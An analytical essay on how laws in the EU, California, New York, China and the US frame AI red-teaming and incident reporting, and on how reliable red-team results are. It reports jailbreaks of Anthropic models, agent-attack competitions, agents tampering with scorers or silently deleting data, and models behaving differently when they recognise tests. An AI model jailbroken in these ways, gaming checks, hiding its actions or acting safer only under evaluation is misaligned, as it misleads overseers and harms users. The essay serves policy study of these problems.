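Tarn's red team spent three weeks attacking Heron in conversation but never tested it on a live database. Whether that was good enough depends on choices that lawmakers make, or leave to others, when they write a testing duty. The testers can be the developer's own staff, hired outsiders or government officials. They need to know which dangers to look for, when to finish and how much access to the model they will get. Someone then has to read the results, and a bad result has to have some consequence, even if it is only a mention in a public report.

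### The EU's duty and the code that fills it in

A single clause in Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", in the text reproduced by Future of Life Institute. The clause doesn't specify a protocol. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that testing may be internal or independent. On this text alone, Tarn could have chosen its own testers and attacks.

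Most of the detail on red-teaming under the EU AI Act is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing this voluntary code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, although according to the chapter, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, which announced its decision in July 2025, must show compliance by other means.

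Signatories must assess every covered model for four risks: loss of control, attacks on computer systems, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also search for other risks of similar scale. During development, the company runs quick, often automated evaluations at "trigger points" that it sets in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or when more users get access. Before the model goes on the market, the company must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

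The Code suggests several methods for this, such as red-teaming, benchmarks and sets of questions. An appendix requires testers to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Asking a few dangerous questions and recording the refusals would not meet that standard.

The Code is stricter than the Act about outside evaluation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model unless it is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or they made reasonable efforts and found nobody suitable. The Code gives examples of adequate access, including access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. These are only examples, and Charnock,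 Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access after release.

The results go into a Model Report, which the company sends to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, includes any reports from outside evaluators, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one on time. The public may get a summary, but only if publication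 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

A company must update the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds. If the reason is the company's own change, such as giving a model new tools, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as similarly safe to another. This schedule suits AI better than a single test before release because it covers new tools and new methods of attack as well as retraining.

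The company largely decides what counts as a bad result, because it defines its own risk tiers and criteria for accepting them. If a model fails those criteria, the company must not release it or, if it is already on sale, must restrict, withdraw or recall it. The AI Office can read the company's reasoning and disagree, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself and order a recall.

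Tarn could have followed the Code conscientiously and still missed the failure. The chapter's preamble tells companies to consider other software into which a model may foreseeably be integrated, which might have led Tarn to the live database. But several thousand lost appointments at one hospital don't obviously fall under any of the four specified risks.

### California and New York: make a promise and publish it

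California and New York require developers to publish how they address catastrophic risk, and large developers must then follow the practices they published. Neither state requires developers to red-team their models.

A large frontier developer's framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews all this before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The developer must review the framework at least yearly. When it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

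Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. After redactions, a reader may learn that testers found no serious biological risk but not which questions they asked.

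The framework is enforceable. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework, and New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both states also prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Unfortunately, enforcing companies' testing promises rewards vague wording. A company that promises 200 hours of testing by outside biologists before every release breaks the law if it stops at 180, while one that promises "testing appropriate to the risk" can stop at 20 and argue that this was appropriate. Developers' lawyers will notice this, and only pressure from customers, rivals or the state gives developers a reason to be specific.

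*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the approach as a way of learning. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. So far, the checking is the weaker part. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028.

### China: an exam with pass marks

China sets the most exact numerical pass marks. The current standard for the security assessment under its Interim Measures on generative AI is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, in force since 1 November 2025. National standards with the GB/T prefix are formally recommendations, but the authorities rely on this one when they consider a filing, so providers have little choice but to follow it. Its pass marks first appeared in a technical document that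 China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
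|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

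The test in the last row prevents a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything political. Its question bank includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and a model that declines to answer more than 15 out of 300 fails.

The test is less rigorous than its numbers suggest, because the 90 percent threshold applies to the whole sample and a model can do terribly on one risk and still pass. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. In a bank of 2,000, that is 2.5 percent, or about 25 questions in a sample of 1,000. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5 percent.

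Providers also write their own question banks, and may run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. Passing means less when providers choose the questions. The state makes up for this by running its own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that local offices of the internet regulator were testing companies' models with batches of questions before approving them. The public sees only that a service is on the list of filings.

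The standard mainly covers the text a model produces. That makes sense for a chatbot whose worst outputs, in the government's view, are text. It would not have helped with Heron, which deleted the appointments without writing anything offensive.

### The US federal government: early access, unpublished terms

The federal arrangement relies on government testers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical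 infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public one.

The length was a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

The order does not specify what happens if a model performs badly, and it states that the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find a problem.

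On 12 June, within ten days of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two Anthropic models. These were Fable 5, which had just launched, and Mythos 5, a related model with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to comply.

Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and adds that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found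 a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

Nobody had agreed beforehand what counted as a bad result, so Anthropic and the government applied different standards. Anthropic thought the relevant standard was a universal jailbreak, but the government acted on what Anthropic considered a narrow one. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, hardly any model could stay on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish its evidence.

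The Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and lifted the remaining controls a few days later. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. The broad launch was approved on 8 July.

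Critics from different political camps concluded that the scheme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it de facto involuntary licensing. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argued that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. He developed the argument in Lawfare in October and listed the questions that the unpublished framework leaves open, including whether developers may share models with foreign governments.

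The legal basis is also doubtful. A Just Security article argued that a mandatory permit system would need statutory authority that the order does not claim, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concluded that export rules fit the Anthropic case poorly. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter".

The critics are right that developers face pressure to take part, but there is less evidence about the framework itself than they imply. The controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6 both came before officials finished the framework in August, and the order's disclaimer never limited the Commerce Department's other powers. A developer may lawfully stay out, but it can't know what would happen if it did, and two of the leading companies have learned that the government can delay or undo a launch.

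Most people also cannot read the terms. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce them despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, which total 30 documents and 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes protect, and privileged communications within government.

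Some companies have apparently read the secret review framework, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is easy to defend, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train on them, but those reasons don't justify hiding the rules on who must be tested, for how long and with what right of appeal. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported in June that the administration had also told a government evaluator to stop publishing its findings on leading models, so the public may be unable to see either the rules or the results.

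### How European banks do it

Banks have a more developed system for tests whose results are too dangerous to publish. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by their supervisors to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018 and revised in 2025 to match DORA.

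The supervisor approves the scope, which must include several or all of the bank's critical functions. An outside firm then studies who might realistically attack this particular bank, and how. Testers turn that intelligence into scenarios and spend at least 12 weeks attacking the bank's live systems. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test and can stop it if something is about to break. The staff who defend the network are not told, so the test shows whether they would notice a real intrusion.

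Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the attack together. The bank writes a plan to fix what went wrong, and the supervisor receives a summary of the findings, the plan and proof that the test followed the rules. The supervisor then issues an attestation, which other supervisors accept, so a bank that operates in six countries doesn't need six tests. The attestation certifies that the bank was properly tested, not that it is secure, and TIBER-EU has no pass or fail.

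| | EU Code of Practice | California and New York | China | US federal order | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developer, normally with outside evaluators | Developer's choice | Provider or a firm it hires; officials also test | Government | Mostly outside testers, under a supervisor |
| Which risks | Four specified risks, plus others of similar scale | Catastrophic risks | 31 risks, mainly about content | Cyber capabilities | Attacks on critical functions |
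| When | During development, before release and at updates | Developer's choice; report due at release | Before public launch | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Normally every three years, on live systems |
| Access | "Appropriate", with examples | Developer's choice | Training data and answers | Not specified in the order | The bank's working systems |
| Who sees results | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public, with redactions | Authorities | Government | Bank and supervisors |
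| After a bad result | No release, by the developer's own criteria | Whatever the framework promises | No filing, so no lawful launch | Nothing specified | A plan to fix the flaws |

Parts of the banking model would transfer well to AI. An attestation would let a regulator in one country rely on a test done in another, so fewer offices would hold copies of the successful attacks. California and the EU have no such arrangement for AI tests. Secret tests of defenders would also be useful. Testers could open ordinary accounts and try to misuse Heron, with only a handful of Tarn's staff aware of the test, to see whether Tarn's monitoring catches them.

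The third is pooled testing. Under DORA, several banks that depend on the same technology supplier can test it together, with one bank in charge. Firms that build products on Heron could do the same, connecting Heron to realistic copies of their databases. Such a test might well have exposed the deletion problem, though a red team that only imitates criminals could still miss damage the model causes while assisting a user.

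Other parts of bank testing would not transfer to general-purpose AI. Testers in a bank know they have succeeded when they reach the payment system, but nobody has a complete list of the harmful things a general-purpose model can do. A three-year cycle is far too slow for models that companies replace within months, and testing only live systems is too late for a model that might help someone build a weapon on the day it is released.

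Weaknesses in AI models are also harder to fix. A bank can fix a weakness that its testers found, but Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A bank also wants to know about its weaknesses because it loses its own money when it is robbed. An AI developer has less reason to look hard, since much of the harm from its model falls on other people. Testing under DORA can rely on established security firms and on formal requirements for testers' qualifications, conduct and insurance, while AI evaluation is a much younger field.

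### Should the law prescribe tests or only disclosure?

The main argument for disclosure is that nobody knows which tests best predict harm. A test written into law may remain there for years after it stops being useful, and companies would then spend their effort on passing it. Disclosure lets companies try different methods and lets everyone else compare the results. Ziosi describes this as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people unprotected. Doubts about how far red-team results can be trusted strengthen the argument, since passing an unreliable test is weak evidence that a system is safe.

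Disclosed red-teaming results are comparable only if companies run comparable tests. If one developer reports that 3 percent of its testers' attacks succeeded and another reports 12 percent, the second may have a weaker model or better testers. A required test also stops a developer from benefiting when it has little to report because it tested carelessly, and it tells companies in advance what they have to achieve.

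A prescribed test can be useful without being public. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the classified federal benchmark is the scaffolding that a workable mandatory system would need. That seems right about the benchmark, but a developer would also need a published threshold, a deadline for the government's decision and a way to challenge the result, all of which are missing.

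The case for prescribing tests is strongest for a few dangers that are severe and fairly well defined, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Regulators could require a common minimum test for those, keep the questions secret and replace them often, and let developers choose and disclose their other tests. The common test should set a separate pass mark for each danger, because an average like China's can hide a complete failure on one of them. For failures like Heron's, a national exam would probably help less than a public note of what the developer didn't test, like the one in Heron's specimen registry entry.

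## How far can red-team results be trusted?

When a red team makes a model fail, it proves that the model can fail in that way. Finding no failures proves much less, because a failure may be rare or may lie somewhere nobody looked, as it did with Heron. But developers and regulators mostly want to conclude that a model is safe, so it matters how strongly a clean result supports that conclusion.

### What a clean result can show

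Suppose that Tarn's testers give Heron 300 tasks, each independent of the others, and Heron fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through all 300 is (1 − p)^300. At a failure rate of 1 percent, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. So if Heron failed more than about 1 percent of the time, the testers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. Statisticians call this figure of 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound. For any large number of clean trials, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer (the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3):

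upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials

If customers use Heron ten million times a day, a failure rate of 1 percent means 100,000 failures a day. The trials can't rule out that many, though the true number could be zero. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, Tarn would need 30 million trials without a failure.

Even the 1 percent bound is optimistic if the trials are not independent. Tarn could also reach 300 runs by running 25 tasks twelve times each, but a model that handles a task well once will probably do so again. In the worst case, those runs count as only 25 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 11 percent.

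The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only 80 percent of them, 300 trials count as only 240, and the bound becomes 1.25 percent. Automated graders do miss failures. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised the monitor several times and checked it against examples that people had identified, but still described the counts as lower bounds.

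The most troublesome assumption is that the trials resemble real use. For accidents, a developer can get fairly close by drawing test tasks from customers' actual work. Attackers are different because they choose their inputs. Suppose Heron gives dangerous help to one prompt in a hundred million. Random trials would almost never find that prompt, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and post it online for others.

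Red teams therefore search for failures instead of sampling at random, so they give up the statistical bound. If skilled attackers succeed in 5 of 1,000 attempts, we learn almost nothing about how often the model fails for ordinary customers. If they never succeed, the value of the result depends on how good they were and how long they tried. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Describing both generations only as "vulnerable" would have been accurate but would have hidden this improvement.

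### What red-teaming exercises have found

Organisers of early red-teaming exercises published too little for outsiders to judge the effort involved. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, two versions of Claude and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. One covered risks to national security, while others covered anything "harmful". Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of failure because it was easy to produce. Two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises, and none disclosed the full cost.

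All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. The exercises may still have been useful, because a developer can fix a problem and then release the model, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the developers had fixed anything. They also found that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their sample was small and consisted of what organisations chose to publish, so their findings are best read as a history of the field's first years.

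Public competitions have since produced much larger numbers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes one on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, where participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of those attempts (roughly 3 percent) succeeded. In one successful attempt, an assistant opened another patient's medical records and disclosed them.

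Gray Swan held another competition from 16 to 27 November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke the safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 percent to 11.4 percent. Because the models, tasks and participants were all different, the similar totals do not show that safeguards had failed to improve since 2025.

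Because attackers can try repeatedly, a success rate of 2.8 percent per attempt can still give them a high chance of succeeding eventually. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.972^100, or about 94 percent. Against the most resistant model, at 0.3 percent, the probability would be 26 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 1,000. These are only rough guides, because real attempts aren't independent. People learn from their failures, and some never succeed. Still, the estimates show why a regulator needs to know whether a reported rate is per attempt or per attacker.

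Results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26 percent, broke anything. If Tarn had picked three of them at random as its red team, there would have been a 40 percent chance that none had broken anything in the competition. Some participants probably barely tried, but the same could be true of a developer's testers, so a report that "three testers found no failures" is hard to interpret unless it gives their skills and hours.

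The tracker, which Gray Swan launched on 1 December, also covers failures that occur without an attacker. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This closely resembles what Heron did at the hospital.

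| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, too wide a gap to be explained by chance. Google's three models range from 8 to 63 percent, so the developer's name tells a buyer little, and the buyer needs the result for the exact version.

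The precise figures deserve less trust than the broad pattern. Gray Swan found Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 equal, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by a researcher who writes as peralice (2026), reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable and about 30 percent for Opus on a different set of tests. The paper describes this work as very tentative. Still, a regulator's choice of which benchmark to require would have determined whether it treated the two models alike or worried much more about Opus.

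### When the model suspects a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release testing, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of test runs. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the model takes the scenario at face value, though this doesn't mean that 96 percent of the results were wrong, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it.

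A model can detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 percent and 11 percent. Awareness had therefore risen, but a tester who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that it had fallen.

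Several experiments suggest that models look safer than they are when they know they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research reported in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and decreased when they added it. In one of peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent.

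OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted the results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

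These findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added revealed both that it was a test and what it was for, and Hsu and Arnesen's work suggests that the purpose is what matters. A model that correctly identifies a test of honesty can behave more honestly than usual, while one that mistakes it for a test of task completion may therefore ignore a warning. Scores can be too high or too low as a result, so lowering them all by a fixed amount would not correct the error.

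A model's ability to recognise when it is being tested is a serious problem for a mandated test. Regulators want a standard procedure so that results are comparable, but a model can easily recognise a procedure that every developer repeats in the same format, and the procedure's purpose may be public knowledge. Keeping the questions secret stops a model from memorising answers but doesn't stop it from recognising the test.

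Testers can reduce the problem by building tasks from real work and by running the same test with and without clues to its purpose. If the scores barely change, the result deserves more trust. Developers don't yet report this consistently. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) examines the company's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to link a choice the model made to its awareness of the test, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, even experts can disagree about what an improvement means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic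 differ over whether newer Claude models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the test.

A model's awareness that it is being tested may not be a good reason to discount a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why an earlier Anthropic model had attacked real people during one of AISI's evaluations. In simulated versions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

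### Do mandates produce box-ticking?

If clean results are weak evidence, a legal duty to red-team may mostly generate paperwork. The developer usually pays for the tests, and every failure the tests reveal costs money to fix and might help a plaintiff in court. If the law requires only that testing take place, the cheapest way to comply is a short test in an area where the model already does well. Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of caution that does little to improve safety. They also cite an older warning by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about the weaknesses they find.

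Changing who does the testing doesn't solve this. Employees may never recommend blocking a release their company wants. Outside testers are freer to recommend it, but they usually have no power to stop the release.

A developer can also meet a red-teaming requirement while testing the wrong thing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current efforts focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Microsoft's account of its practice, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), acknowledges healthy scepticism about how well red-teaming works and describes the aim as imitating real attacks on complete systems. Tarn tested Heron only in conversation, which fell short of that aim.

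Supporters of a mandate can accept that red-team results have limits and still want a written record of the testing. Suppose two developers both report that they found no serious failures, but one spent 40 hours of its own staff's time and the other spent 4,000 hours and brought in outside biologists. Their claims look identical unless there is a record of what each did. With that record, a regulator can ask the first company why it stopped so soon, and a customer can see which uses nobody tried. A careless developer must either admit in writing how little it did or make a false statement, which is much riskier than keeping quiet.

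That is a good argument for compulsory reporting, even if red-teaming isn't a reliable test of safety, but a poor one for a certificate that says a model "passed", because a certificate hides the details that reveal weak testing. Readers of the record also need to know what adequate testing looks like, and the record can list only the gaps that the developer knows about. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

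### What a filed report should contain

Feffer and colleagues listed questions to guide red-teaming exercises, covering what the team tests, who is on it, what resources it has and what happens to the findings. Most could serve as headings in a report to a regulator. The table keeps only the items a third party would need to interpret a result, adds a check for evaluation awareness, and shows the entries for Tarn's three weeks on Heron.

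| Item | What the developer should state | Tarn's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dangers and uses tested, and known gaps | Misuse in conversation; no long sessions, no live databases |
| Effort | Testers' number, skills and hours; computation and cost | Six employees, about 700 hours in total; no outside specialists |
| Access | Whether testers had only the public interface or more; safeguards on or off | Public interface, safeguards on |
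| Model version | Exact version, with its instructions and tools; changes since the test | Version 0.9, no tools; Tarn then retrained it and released 1.1 |
| Success criteria | What counted as a failure, fixed in advance; how often the grader errs | Working malicious code; grader missed 4 of 50 known failures |
| Results | Attempts and failures for each danger; whether clues to the test's purpose changed them | 31 failures in 400 attempts with split requests; Tarn did not test the effect of clues |
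| Failures left unfixed | What still goes wrong, and why the developer accepted it | 2 failures in 400 attempts after retraining; Tarn relies on monitoring accounts |

Tarn's answers would have raised at least two questions before the hospital lost any appointments. The first is why Tarn tested the model without tools when customers would connect it to other software. The second is whether results from an earlier version, which Tarn never sold, still held for version 1.1. Retraining to fix one flaw can introduce another, and Tarn repeated only the malicious-code tests on the new version.

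Developers will be most reluctant to fill in the last row because it gives critics a list of known faults, but a regulator should be suspicious if the row is empty. AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a developer that reports no remaining failures is more likely to have stopped looking for them than to have fixed them all.

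## What must be reported as an incident, to whom and how fast?

Customers or attackers later find some of the failures that a red team misses. Whether the developer must report them depends on how the law defines an incident. The definitions differ so much that the theft of a model's weights can require a report within five days in the EU and no report in California or New York.

### California and New York: what the model did

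New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) copies California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word. Each of the definition's four clauses has conditions that considerably narrow what counts.

Under California's bill, stolen or altered weights count as an incident only if someone is hurt as a result. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

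Harm from a catastrophic risk has to pass the much higher threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Finally, the harm must come from "a single incident". If a model attacked the computers of 60 hospitals on 60 different days and one patient died each time, a developer could argue that no single incident came near the threshold. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question.

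Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes a single death or injury, but neither statute defines "loss of control". If Heron had been a frontier model when it deleted the hospital's appointments, Tarn's lawyers could have argued that nobody lost control of it, because the hospital could have switched it off at any time. The patients' lawyers could have replied that Heron did something nobody had asked for and nobody stopped.

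Only the deception clause applies when nobody has been harmed. The clause requires that the model deceive its developer, so lying to a customer is not enough. The deception must also show materially greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

### The EU: what happened to people

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident almost entirely by the harm it causes rather than by how the model behaved. The term covers an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms the Act lists.

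Suppose a nurse injects the wrong dose of a drug because Heron recommended it, and the patient dies. In the EU this is a serious incident even though the nurse gave the injection, because indirect causes count. In California it would probably not be reportable, even if Heron were a frontier model. Nobody stole or tampered with the weights, one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, the error was not deliberate deception, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

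The clause on fundamental rights has no counterpart in the American laws. It could cover a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants, even though nobody is physically hurt. Under *Article 73* of the Act, makers of AI medical devices and some providers that already report incidents under equivalent EU rules need to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't apply before December 2027. The European Commission (2025) explicitly excluded general-purpose models from its draft guidance on Article 73. It planned to issue the final guidance during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

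### Broader definitions outside the law

The Commission's draft also aims to follow the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition of an AI incident is meant as a global benchmark. The OECD's list of harms resembles the EU's, but injuries and damage do not have to be serious, and the list adds harm to communities and breaches of labour and intellectual-property rights. The AI Incident Database goes further by accepting "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so its editors can include an event before anyone has proved what happened.

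If a clerk had restored the hospital's appointments within the hour, only the database would clearly have counted the deletion as an incident. The database's totals therefore can't show how many reports regulators should expect or whether companies are failing to file them.

### Deadlines and recipients

The table's deadlines for general-purpose models come from the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The Act only requires reporting "without undue delay", so a company that hasn't signed the Code has no fixed deadline.

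| Law | Event | Deadline | Clock starts | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | On discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
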